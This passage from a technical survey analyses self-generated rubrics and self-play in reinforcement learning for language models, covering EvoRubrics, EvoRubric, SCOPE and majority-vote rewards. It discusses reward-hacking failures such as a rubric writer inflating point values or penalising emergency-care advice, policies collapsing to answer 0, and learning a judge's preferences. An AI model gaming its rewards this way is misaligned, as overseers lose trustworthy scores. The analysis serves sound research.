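The policy learns nothing from saturated criteria, so it seems natural to reward the writer for criteria on which the current answers differ. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea and uses it to train models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. The policy and the writer share one base model but have separate adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that can be switched on and off. For each question, the policy writes four answers and the writer produces four rubrics. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then scores every answer under every rubric.

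A smaller example with three answers and two rubrics shows how both rewards come from the same grid of scores.

| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Answer C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Writer's separation reward | 0.33 | 0.08 | |

An answer's reward is the average of its row, and a rubric's separation reward is the standard deviation of its column. The two rubrics rank the answers in opposite orders. The average rewards follow Rubric 1's order because its scores are further apart, so answer A gets an advantage of +1.22 and answer C gets −1.22. Rubric 1's separation reward is also four times as large as Rubric 2's.

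The standard deviation doesn't depend on which answers score highest. If Rubric 1 reversed its scores, giving A 0.1 and C 0.9, it would still earn 0.33. The averages would become 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, and the policy would learn from C instead. This is a realistic danger, as in one training run's rubric for a request about urgent warning signs in severe throat swelling. The rubric deducts 7 points for listing specific medical signs and 6 points for an answer that "provides clear instructions on when to seek emergency care immediately". Answers will differ on both criteria, so both increase separation while penalizing good advice.

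The writer can also increase separation by changing only the points. As in *RAR^2*, faults subtract points, but only the positive points count in the denominator. Suppose two answers both meet the only positive criterion, and one of them also has the only fault. If the criterion is worth +8 points and the fault −8, the answers score 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Changing the points to +1 and −10 makes the scores 1 and −9 and the standard deviation 5, so the separation reward is ten times as large for the same verdicts. The published formulas set no lower limit on scores to prevent this.

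Ding and colleagues do not rely on separation alone. The writer's reward has four terms, each with a weight of 0.25:

- Separation is the standard deviation described above.
- Diversity is higher when the criteria in a rubric differ in meaning, as measured by a separate language model that turns each one into a list of numbers.
- Alignment is the judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how similar the rubric is to one written by physicians for the same question, divided by 10.
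- Constructiveness is the average improvement in an answer's score on the physicians' rubric after the policy revises it using the new rubric.

Constructiveness is the best safeguard against criteria that reward the wrong behavior. A rubric that deducts points for urging emergency care should lead to worse revisions, which should score lower on the physicians' rubric. But this check works only because physicians have already written a rubric for every training question, so in this version expert criteria take the place of a correct answer.

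Before reinforcement learning, Ding and colleagues trained both models on example answers from DeepSeek-R1. The table compares the models at this starting point with the models after training on the physicians' fixed rubrics and after training with Ding and colleagues' method.

| Test | 4B, start | 4B, fixed rubrics | 4B, new method | 8B, start | 8B, fixed rubrics | 8B, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
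| HealthBench Hard (% of points) | 23.8 | 27.8 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 38.3 | 42.3 |
| RaR-Medicine (% of points) | 45.7 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | 7.5 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| FollowBench (% meeting all constraints) | 38.8 | 32.5 | 53.9 | 59.3 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

The new method beats the fixed rubrics in all eight comparisons. The smaller model's gains look larger than they are because training on example answers had lowered its scores. Before that stage, it scored 56.0% on RaR-Medicine and 47.8% on FollowBench.

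Each figure comes from a single run, and the results for the other methods in the comparison were erratic. Training with the online rubrics of Rezaei and colleagues lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench Hard from 23.8% to 8.0%, but raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 34.3% to 37.7%. The version Ding and colleagues tested also differed slightly from the original method, because it let the new criteria accumulate, whereas Rezaei and colleagues discarded them after every step.

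DeepSeek-V3.2 was also the judge in both training and testing. It gave the trained 4-billion-parameter model 36.6% on HealthBench Hard and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, 33.0%. The small model may have become better at medical conversations, or it may have learned what this judge scores highly.

The results are weaker on RubricBench, which contains 1,147 pairs of answers with a human preference for each pair. Rubrics from the trained 4-billion-parameter writer led a judge to the human choice in 51.9% of pairs, up from 48.9% without training. For the 8-billion-parameter writer, the figure rose from 50.0% to 52.4%. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it is not clear that the trained writers do better than chance. The benchmark may simply be hard, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached only 53.0%.

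Some of the benefit didn't require training the writer. A version with a frozen writer also beat the physicians' fixed rubrics, though it scored below the full method. Ding and colleagues suggest that rubrics from the policy's own base model suit the policy better than rubrics from outside. Averaging four rubrics per question may also have helped by reducing the effect of any single bad one. Training took 60.5 hours with the full method and 33.9 hours with fixed rubrics.

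### Adding validity checks and agreement between rubrics

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds other checks to deal with the weaknesses of the separation reward. Beyond that reward, its method has little in common with the similarly named EvoRubrics (Ding et al.). EvoRubric (Guan et al.) uses one set of parameters as both policy and writer, and its training reward uses no physician's rubric. Training follows these steps for each question.

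1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. The writer reads the answers and the existing criteria, then proposes four separate sets of new ones. It can return an empty set if nothing is missing.
3. A frozen copy of the model from before training rejects criteria with any of six faults, such as a factual error, a duplicate of an existing criterion or a reward for length.
4. A separate frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, marks all eight answers on the criteria that remain.
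5. For each set, the method calculates the correlation between its scores for the eight answers and the average of the other sets' scores. A set is eligible if this exceeds 0.2.
6. The eligible set with the highest correlation adds its criteria to a memory for that question, which holds up to ten. Criteria that every answer now satisfies leave the memory, followed by the oldest ones if it is too full.

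The writer's reward, leaving aside penalties for too many criteria and too much text, is

v + v × d + v × ρ

where v is the share of proposed criteria that pass the validity check, d is the share of those on which at least two answers differ, and ρ is the correlation with the other sets, or zero if it is negative. If a set has five criteria, of which four are valid and three of those separate the answers, and its correlation is 0.5, the reward is 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.8.

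Unlike in Ding and colleagues' method, the writer here can't gain by inflating the points, because d counts criteria and a correlation doesn't depend on scale. A criterion for a rare mistake also counts as much as one for a common mistake. The policy's reward is its score on a fixed rubric, which the model wrote before training, plus an average of its scores on the remembered and newly written criteria. The fixed and changing parts have the same range, so the changing criteria can't easily dominate the reward. *RARE* (2026) limits changes further by replacing only saturated criteria and keeping all the others. It scores the replacements on the same answers before updating the policy.

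In an example about storing insulin, the fixed rubric rewarded answers for giving the general rule that opened insulin keeps for up to 28 days at room temperature. One of the policy's answers mentioned that insulin degludec keeps for up to 56 days. After comparing the answers, the writer proposed a criterion requiring durations for specific types of insulin. The 56-day figure is correct, but the comparison could show only that the answers differed, so the writer and the validity check had to rely on what the model already knew.

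Guan and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine, writing and science, using 3,000 questions for each, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The final answers were graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from a different developer than the policy or the training judge. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Benchmark | Fixed rubrics | Changing rubrics, untrained writer | Changing rubrics, trained writer |
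|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 38.9 ± 0.3 | 39.5 ± 0.6 | 45.1 ± 0.7 |
| LLMEval-Med | 53.0 ± 0.5 | 51.7 ± 0.6 | 53.8 ± 0.8 |
| WritingBench | 65.1 ± 0.7 | 66.0 ± 0.9 | 67.6 ± 0.9 |
| Creative Writing | 41.8 ± 1.1 | 42.4 ± 1.3 | 45.9 ± 1.3 |
| ResearchQA | 65.8 ± 0.4 | 66.3 ± 0.5 | 69.0 ± 0.6 |
| Average | 52.90 | 53.19 | 56.28 |

With 14 billion parameters, the averages were 59.05, 59.07 and 61.13. This is the strongest evidence so far that a writer can learn useful criteria without correct answers. The HealthBench result is especially convincing because physicians wrote the test criteria, while the model wrote the training criteria. The gain of 5.6 points is also many times the variation between seeds. On LLMEval-Med, the gain over fixed rubrics is small enough to be due to chance.

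Having an untrained writer change the rubrics added only 0.29 points for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger. With GPT-4.1, a stronger untrained writer, the smaller model reached 42.3 on HealthBench, 2.9 points below the full method. Using GPT-4.1 cost about $186 per run. When Guan and colleagues removed only the writer's training signal from their system, the score fell from 45.1 to 41.6. Training the writer therefore seems to account for more than half of the 5.6-point gain, and the validity check, memory and selection rules for the rest.

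Removing other parts also lowered the medical scores.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| Without the separation reward | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| Without agreement between rubrics | 40.8 | 50.2 |
| Without the memory | 42.3 | 52.4 |
| Without the validity check | 43.1 | 47.8 |

Separation made the largest difference on HealthBench. Without it, the method did no better than fixed rubrics. On LLMEval-Med, removing the validity check left the policy scoring below the untrained model's 49.3, and invalid criteria built up in the memory. Separation thus finds criteria the policy can learn from, but another check is needed to make sure that what it learns is correct.

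### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose a model wrongly believes that aspirin is a suitable treatment for a feverish child. All four of its rubrics may then include a criterion that rewards recommending aspirin, and so correlate strongly. The frozen copy that checks validity started with the same belief, so it may accept this criterion. If only some answers recommend aspirin, the criterion also separates them. It can therefore get full marks on all three parts of the reward in EvoRubric. Guan et al. acknowledge that consensus does not establish correctness.

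Adding more votes doesn't help if the voters share a bias. If a question has two possible answers and each independent attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority of nine attempts is right about 73% of the time, and the majority of 65 about 95%. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, these figures become 27% and 5%. More votes give a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for training. If the reward goes to the majority answer, the probability of the policy's most likely answer tends towards 1. If that answer is wrong, the reward rises without any gain in accuracy.

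Mathematics and science questions are useful for testing this because researchers can hide the answers during training and check them afterwards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on science questions. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer regardless of the question, and because all its attempts agreed, they all earned full reward. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answered 0.

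Rewarding agreement can also stop a policy from exploring before anything so obvious happens. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) used TTRL, a method that treats the majority answer as correct, to train a 4-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest. Before training, the model solved 10.0% of them on a single attempt and 32.4% when it had 16 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 16.7% in both cases, because it solved the same five problems every time and never solved the other 25. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports the same kind of convergence in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose attempts came to agree much faster when rewards were based on majority votes than when they were based on the true answers.

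Zhou and colleagues propose EVOL-RL, which keeps the majority vote but also rewards novelty. Each attempt gets a novelty score u from 0 to 1, based on how little its reasoning resembles that of the other attempts. Its reward is

0.5 + 0.5u if it gives the majority answer, and −1 + 0.5u if it doesn't

so any majority answer beats any minority answer, and novelty decides the order within each group. The method also adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choice of words varied, and lets rare successful answers gain probability faster than the usual clipping rule allows.

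After training on the 2024 AIME problems, the same model solved 20.6% of them with one attempt and 40.9% with 16. On the 2025 contest, which it hadn't trained on, it solved 17.1% and 42.0%, compared with 4.6% and 18.5% for TTRL. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one attempt was right when the majority answer was wrong. In runs on a larger set of problems, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% between steps 40 and 105 with TTRL, and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL.

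The novelty reward probably doesn't directly protect those correct answers. Suppose six of eight attempts share a wrong answer and two are right. Under a plain majority vote, each right attempt has an advantage of −1.73. With the novelty reward, and the six wrong attempts evenly spread in novelty, the right attempts have advantages of about −1.3 and −2.0, so training still discourages both, by nearly as much on average. The novelty reward mainly spreads the majority's answers over different lines of reasoning, and the bonus for varied wording helps keep other answers possible. In the runs on the AIME problems, removing the wording bonus cut the 16-attempt score on the 2025 contest from 42.0% to 27.8%, whereas removing the novelty reward cut it only to 37.4%.

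It is reasonable to think that wrong votes often do little harm. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) distinguishes the share of questions with a correct majority answer from the share of attempts that get the reward they deserve. If three of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other five give five different wrong answers, the vote is wrong, but those five correctly receive no reward. If seven agree on a wrong answer and the eighth gives a different wrong answer, only the eighth gets the right reward. Wrong votes therefore do the least damage early in training, while answers are still scattered. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a majority-vote reward have a common component across a whole batch of questions. Errors that push the policy in unrelated directions largely cancel out, but those that all push it the same way, for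 example towards answering 0, add up.

A shared habit is more likely when all the votes come from one model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that refinements of majority voting reduce this problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. One alternative is to seek agreement among different models, which Li and colleagues tried with EVOLM. They replaced its single judge with five small ones from four model families and, in one version, rewarded rubrics on which the judges agreed. These rubrics ranked answers more accurately on JudgeBench, at 50.4% against 44.4%, but the policy's average fell from 69.3% to 67.7%. EVOLM's results vary too much for that drop to show that several judges are worse than one. Even judges from different developers can share a preference for long or confident answers, and their agreement would then hide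 the error.

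## Letting the model set its own tasks as well as the criteria

RLCER, EVOLM and EvoRubric all write new criteria during training, but their list of questions stays the same. New criteria for the same questions only postpone saturation. Suppose a policy's answers about storing insulin already cover temperature, shelf life, the differences between types and when to throw a pen away. A criteria writer rewarded for separating the answers can still find something that half of them leave out, but that detail is increasingly likely to be padding. By then the policy has learned what it can from the question and needs a different one.

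Stronger models seem to stop benefiting from a fixed list of questions sooner. In some *SPELL* runs, Yang and colleagues had a model write its own questions about a collection of documents, and in others they trained it on a fixed list that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written in advance about the same collection. The fixed list did as well as self-written questions for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, whose average over six benchmarks rose from 26.7 to 40.8 with the list and to 40.6 with its own questions. For a much stronger 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, self-written questions added 2.0 points and the fixed list added nothing.

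### How SCOPE writes and grades its tasks

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) has a model write both the tasks and the criteria for open-ended work. It uses three copies of one model: a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver (the policy) that answers them, and a frozen Judge that writes the rubrics and grades the answers. Each iteration has six steps.

1. The Challenger receives a Wikipedia article and one of four task types: a question needing a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of formal writing. It makes one to three searches for related material and writes a task that depends on what it found.
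2. The Judge rejects tasks that have nothing to do with the article, or that name people and things too vaguely for anyone to look them up.
3. For each remaining task, the Judge reads the source material and writes three to five criteria of equal weight.
4. The Solver, which sees only the task, searches Wikipedia and writes eight answers. The Judge marks each criterion as met or missed.
5. GRPO trains the Challenger for 20 steps, rewarding tasks of medium difficulty.
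6. The updated Challenger writes a new batch. SCOPE keeps tasks on which the Solver averages between 0.2 and 0.8, and GRPO trains the Solver on them for 20 steps.

The Solver's reward is mainly its rubric score, which shrinks when an answer exceeds 1,024 tokens. The Challenger's reward for difficulty depends on g, the Solver's average rubric score on the task, and a target τ:

f(g) = max(0, 1 − |g − τ| / min(τ, 1 − τ))

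With τ = ½, this becomes 1 − 2|g − ½|. A task on which the Solver averages 0.3 earns 1 − 2 × 0.2, or 0.6. An average of 0.5 earns the maximum of 1, and an average of 0.8 earns 0.4. R-Zero's challenger has the same reward, but with g replaced by p, the share of attempts that give the most common answer.

This substitution weakens the reward. Under a pass-or-fail check, an average of 0.5 means that half the answers passed, which is the widest possible spread. Under a rubric, it can also mean that all eight answers met the same two criteria out of four. The Challenger then gets full marks even though the Solver can learn nothing from the task's rubric scores. This could happen if the Judge misread the article and wrote two criteria that no correct answer could meet. Kwan and colleagues justify the target by noting that the variance of scores with average g cannot exceed g(1 − g), which is largest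 at ½, but the actual variance can still be zero. *J-Zero* avoids the problem by choosing the Solver's tasks according to the standard deviation of their scores, although that also favours tasks on which the judge is inconsistent.

### Results against curated prompts

For comparison, Kwan and colleagues trained the same models on about 9,000 curated prompts from *DR Tulu*, using rubrics from stronger models and the same frozen Judge as the grader. The table gives average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks and seven benchmarks of short factual questions.

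| Model | Open-ended, start | Open-ended, curated | Open-ended, SCOPE | Short answers, start | Short answers, curated | Short answers, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

An OpenAI model not used in training graded the open-ended tests, so the gains are unlikely to come from adapting to the training judge. Some of the improvement over the starting models comes from learning to use the search tool, which Kwan and colleagues say happened during the first iteration. For Qwen2.5-7B, that iteration accounted for 6.5 of the 10.4 points gained. Training on the curated prompts would have taught the same skill, so comparing the two methods is more informative than comparing the trained models with the starting ones.

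On the open-ended tests, SCOPE roughly equals the curated prompts. Its most consistent advantage is in creative writing, where it leads by 2.0, 7.4 and 5.9 points. Without that benchmark, the differences in the averages are +1.3, +0.8 and −1.4. Kwan and colleagues attribute the creative-writing gains to skills that transfer from tasks grounded in documents. Their ablation suggests a simpler explanation, that the gains depended on practice at writing, even though that practice consisted of essays and reports. When they removed writing tasks from Qwen3-8B's training, its creative-writing score was 20.3, compared with 28.4 for the full method and 24.9 before training.

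Matching the curated prompts is still a considerable result, since SCOPE needed no human-written questions and no stronger model, though it takes more computing time. *SCOPE* describes itself as the first data-free self-play method for open-ended tasks, but a month earlier *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) had described a closely related method, in which one model writes the tasks, answers and rubrics. It reported gains on healthcare questions, creative writing and instruction following.

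### Whether the task writer has to keep learning

To test whether the Challenger needed further training, Kwan and colleagues froze it after the first iteration and kept training the Solver. Over the next two iterations, Qwen3-8B's average rose by 0.8 points, from 39.7 to 40.5. When both roles kept training, it rose by 3.4 points, to 43.1. The Solver's average rubric score during training stayed near one half when both roles trained (0.53, 0.50 and 0.48 in the three iterations), but reached 0.71 with the frozen Challenger.

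Kwan and colleagues conclude that the Solver had outgrown the tasks, but an average of 0.71 is some way short of saturation. If every task had a pass-or-fail reward and a pass rate of 71%, all eight answers would receive the same reward in only about 6% of groups, and the standard deviation would be 0.45, against a maximum of 0.50. The average may combine mastered tasks with much harder ones, but the kind of task probably mattered as well. A frozen Challenger would have kept asking for facts that one article contains. Given an article about the cargo ship *El Faro*, the first Challenger asked which hurricane it was near when it sank and how many crew members died. The third asked whether the loss was an unavoidable storm casualty or a preventable failure, which requires evidence from the accident investigation.

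*SPELL* provides a second test with a different source of difficulty. Its questioner reads up to five documents from a larger set and writes a question with a reference answer. The responder receives the whole set and has to find the relevant documents among the others. The questioner also keeps its last three solvable questions in view, with instructions to write something harder. Its reward is

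exp(−(r − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 0.5/3

where r is the responder's success rate, and it falls to zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A question that the model can answer without the documents costs the questioner 0.5. Yang and colleagues add that a wrong reference answer usually produces a success rate near 0 or 1, so this reward discourages such questions too. SCOPE loses some of that protection by giving partial credit.

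Freezing *SPELL*'s questioner cut the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 47.2 to 42.6, erasing about half of the model's gain over its starting score of 38.2. Most of the loss came from questions that combine facts from several documents, where the score fell from 63.1 to 50.9. On financial reports, it fell by only 0.3. Updating the task writer therefore helped in two methods with different tasks and graders, but the benefit depends heavily on what the solver is learning to do.

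The gains still shrank when the Challenger was updated. In a longer SCOPE run on Qwen3-8B, six successive iterations added 2.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 points.

### Why the rubric writer needs the document

The Judge in SCOPE writes rubrics and grades answers against them, and Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the model for each job separately. They started from the Solver after its first iteration and trained it for one more. The Solver's average score was between 41.5 and 42.2 with graders of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter rubric writer with one of 4 billion lowered the average by 2.8 points, more than the 2.2 that the second iteration had added. Using a rubric writer with 32 billion parameters raised it by only 0.5.

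Judging by the rubrics, a larger grader probably adds little once the criteria are exact, because a small grader can already check them. One task is to summarise the events behind a plan to build an arena in Bellevue, Washington. The smallest model's criteria include that the answer "accurately summarises financial details and project goals", which almost any answer on the subject might seem to meet. The 8-billion-parameter model's criteria require the $150 million cost and the purchase of a basketball franchise for $125,000 in 2003, and a small grader can check whether those figures appear. Shao and colleagues found in *DR Tulu* that searching before writing a rubric made its criteria more specific in the same way.

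The drawback of exact criteria is that they reward whatever the source contains. A good summary might leave out the price of the franchise, and a planning task has many good answers that no article mentions. If the article is wrong, the Solver earns its reward by repeating the error.

### The argument about learnable information

SCOPE's design follows an argument by Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They hold that self-play stalls when it produces more data without producing more for the model to learn. To define this, they treat learning as compression. For data X, the best model available to a learner with limited capacity and computing time is the P that minimizes

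|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of a description of the model itself, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode what the model fails to predict. The length of the best P is the learnable information, also called epiplexity, and the rest looks random to that learner. A million zeros contain little of either. A million coin tosses contain a lot of randomness but nothing to learn. A million characters of computer code contain plenty of reusable structure, though a learner with too little capacity may find only part of it.

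In a closed loop, the tasks, answers and grades all come from the same parameters. The data processing inequality then applies. If W is some fact about the world, M is the model and D is data that the model generates without outside help, then

I(W; D) ≤ I(W; M)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A model that has the wrong date for a treaty cannot find the right one by questioning itself. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* draws the strongest conclusion from this: in a loop without outside signals, task-relevant information can only decrease, so collapse is the predicted outcome.

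The inequality ignores how much computation is needed to use information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero's games against itself added no information about chess in this sense, but they still took the program from random moves to beating the computer champion. Liu and colleagues accept the general point and explain it with functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from the product is slow. A task writer can therefore set a problem harder than any it had to solve, and the solver can learn from whatever structure the solution has. Liu and colleagues claim that a closed loop can make a model's implicit information usable but is limited to what the model held at the start, which is a narrower claim than the inequality suggests.

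Kwan and colleagues turn this into two conditions. With d for the document, q for the task and G for the rubric, they require I(q; d) > 0 and I(G; d | q) > 0. The task must depend on the document, and the rubric must contain information from the document that the task does not reveal. A useless rubric can score highly on the second quantity, which they call a direct measure of the learnable information. If the rubric for the *El Faro* question required the ship's length to the nearest metre, it would depend closely on the document but would not help the Solver learn why the ship sank.

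Much of the hidden material may also not have been new to the model, since language models are usually trained on Wikipedia before this kind of training. Early in the SCOPE runs, the Solvers searched less while their rubric scores rose, because they were answering from memory. Later, they improved at both searching and using what they found. In one test, Kwan and colleagues paired the first Solver's searches with the third Solver's answers, and the reverse. On questions that link several articles, better searching added 3.6 points and better answering added 0.9. On simpler factual questions, the figures were 0.6 and 2.7. Because these gains came from skills rather than stored facts, the documents may have helped mainly by giving the Judge something exact to grade against.

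Liu and colleagues' experiments do not settle the central claim. They estimated the learnable information in programming puzzles by adding up how much worse a model predicted each token on first seeing it than after training. Puzzles that require writing a program contained much more learnable information than puzzles that require predicting an input or output. Over repeated rounds of self-play, this amount fluctuated sharply, while the solver got worse and the puzzles became repetitive. But the set-up followed *Absolute Zero*, in which, as Zhao and colleagues stress, an outside environment supplies feedback, so self-play stalled even though the loop was partly open to outside information. No run tested whether adding documents would help.

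### Self-play without documents

The claim can also be tested against systems that write their own tasks with no source material. *Language Self-Play*, by Kuba and colleagues, treats the problem as a game:

min over Challengers, max over Solvers, of the average of R(q, a)

where R is a reward model's score for answer a to instruction q. One model plays both roles. The Challenger's reward is the negative of the Solver's average score, so it always favours harder tasks. *J-Zero* does the same, with a reward of 1 minus the average score and a penalty for repetition. The table compares this with the rewards that peak at one half.

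| Solver's average score | SCOPE | *SPELL* | *J-Zero*, before the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A reward that is highest when the Solver fails completely favours nonsense and impossible requests. After 1,000 iterations, Kuba and colleagues' Challenger produced a request for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The Solver's answer gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is about 11 times. A rubric based on an article about diving could have exposed the error, but the scorers had only their own knowledge to rely on.

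Kuba and colleagues found that some of these contests degenerated into what they called "adversarial nonsense". They prevented this by adding a quality score Q, out of seven, from a frozen copy of the starting model. The Solver's reward becomes R + Q, and the Challenger's becomes −R + Q, averaged over the answers. Two of the seven points depend on whether the instruction is clear, so nonsense lowers the Challenger's reward. The other five depend on the answer, so the Challenger gains most from instructions whose answers the frozen copy rates highly and the reward model rates poorly. Some of these instructions will reveal real weaknesses in the Solver, and others only a mistake by one of the scorers.

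The quality score barely helped the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, but it mattered more when Kuba and colleagues started from a model they had already trained on an existing set of instructions. That model's win rate against the original rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it. These figures count ties separately, so a model matched against itself would win about a third of the time. Kuba and colleagues accept that the reward model's judgement limits how much the method can achieve.

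*J-Zero* suggests that training can stall because of the scoring, even when the model still has more to learn. Its 4-billion-parameter policy improved through ten iterations without any documents, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. With a frozen judge, it improved at a similar rate for three iterations and then levelled off, finishing at 52.7 and 16.4. In some of the judge's training pairs, one answer is ranked higher only because it was produced with more computation. The model splits a task into parts, answers each one and combines the results, and the combined answer counts as better than a direct one. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with this ranking in only 21.1% of pairs in the first iteration, but in roughly 70% to 80% of them later.

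*J-Zero* is not a closed loop, though. Its judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already learned from preference data, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge passing to the policy. *G-Zero* (2026) is a better example of a closed loop because it uses neither documents nor a judge. One role writes questions with hints, and the other learns to prefer the answers it writes with a hint over those it writes without one. In *J-Zero*'s comparison, *G-Zero* peaked at the second iteration and gained only 1.3 points on open-ended tasks with the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.1 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues' argument predicts this pattern, but repetitive questions could also explain it. *R-Diverse* found that the questions in such loops can look varied while repeating the same underlying patterns, and *OCNR* reports that rewarding unfamiliar questions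 reduces the decline. If novelty alone helps, the model still had knowledge that the loop had not used.

The strongest evidence against a simple version of the closed-loop claim comes from *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with two randomly initialized models. One writes short programs, a simple simulated computer runs them, and the other learns to predict the output. Neither model trained on natural data, although the researchers used results on text and DNA to choose the training settings. With more compute, the second model became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music. Progress was much slower when the programs came from a fixed distribution, so the changing tasks mattered. The researchers did not reward the program writer for difficulty, because a program can make its output arbitrarily hard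 to predict by adding random bytes. They instead rewarded programs whose output would move the learner further in the direction of its recent progress.

Presumably only general structure, such as copying and nesting, carried over to natural data, since no program could have supplied a fact like the date of a treaty. Documents should therefore matter most for tasks that depend on facts. Running SCOPE with its Challenger and Judge working from memory on the same task types could test this directly, but Kwan and colleagues' ablations don't include such a run.

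## Deciding when to update the policy and when to update the criteria

The criteria writer trains on the policy's answers and the policy trains on the writer's rubrics, so updating either one changes what the other learns from. A poor schedule can waste training. A policy that already meets every criterion learns nothing from more training on those criteria, and a writer may keep writing criteria to correct faults that no longer appear in the answers.

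The policy and the criteria can also go in circles without the answers getting better. If the rubric writer asks for brevity, the policy shortens its answers. The writer may then ask for detail to tell those answers apart, and the cycle can repeat. Training can also settle too early, when the policy learns to give near-copies of one safe answer and no rubric can distinguish them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator as risks of coupled updates.

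### Updating both at every step

Ding and colleagues update both roles at every training step, using the same grid of scores for both, so that each role trains against the other's latest behaviour. The drawback is that a rise in the average reward could come from either better answers or easier criteria.

*ARCO* (2026), a method for agents that act in several steps, also trains both roles on the same attempts. For the first few passes through the data, the policy learns only from whether it completed the task, while the rubric model trains on its attempts. After that, the policy starts learning from the rubric scores. This schedule requires a way to check the final outcome, which essay writing doesn't have.

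The case for frequent updates depends on the writer needing fresh answers. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tested this by training a policy against a first version of the writer, then updating the writer on answers from either the original policy or the new one. The new policy's answers worked better. Training the policy further also gave better results on all four generation benchmarks with the updated writer than with the previous one. But the updated writer had more training, so fresh answers may not explain all of that second gain.

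### Alternating in blocks

The usual alternative is to freeze one role while the other trains. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains an agent to predict court judgments, keeps its rubrics fixed during each round of policy training, then revises them using the new policy's attempts. *SkillRubric* (2026) alternates updates so that the effect of each change can be identified. It scores identical attempts with the old and proposed rubrics, so any difference in score must come from the rubric. It also compares the current rubric with a fixed verdict on whether each attempt succeeded. The rubric is too lenient if it passes failed attempts and too strict if it fails successful ones.

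*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for alternating updates. Its method, Rubric-ARM, trains a criteria writer and a judge, but no policy. Each training example has two answers and a label for the preferred one. The writer produces a rubric, the judge uses it to choose an answer, and a choice that matches the label earns a reward of 1. Each cycle trains the judge first, then the writer.

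The argument concerns gradient variance, which is how much an update's direction depends on the luck of sampling. Let p be the probability that the judge chooses correctly with a given rubric. Let u_j and u_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the judge's verdict and the writer's rubric. Then

judge's variance, with the rubric fixed = p(1 − p)‖u_j‖²

writer's variance, with the judge fixed = E[p(1 − p)‖u_r‖²] + Var(p u_r)

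The rubric writer's gradient has an extra variance term, which comes from differences between the rubrics it might write. If the judge has a 70% chance of being correct under every rubric and both gradients have size 1, the variance is 0.21 for the judge and 0.21 + 0.49 = 0.70 for the writer. Xu and colleagues conclude that training the judge first gives the writer a steadier signal.

Their theorem assumes that

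‖u_r‖ / ‖u_j‖ > √((1 − p) / (1 − p + Cp))

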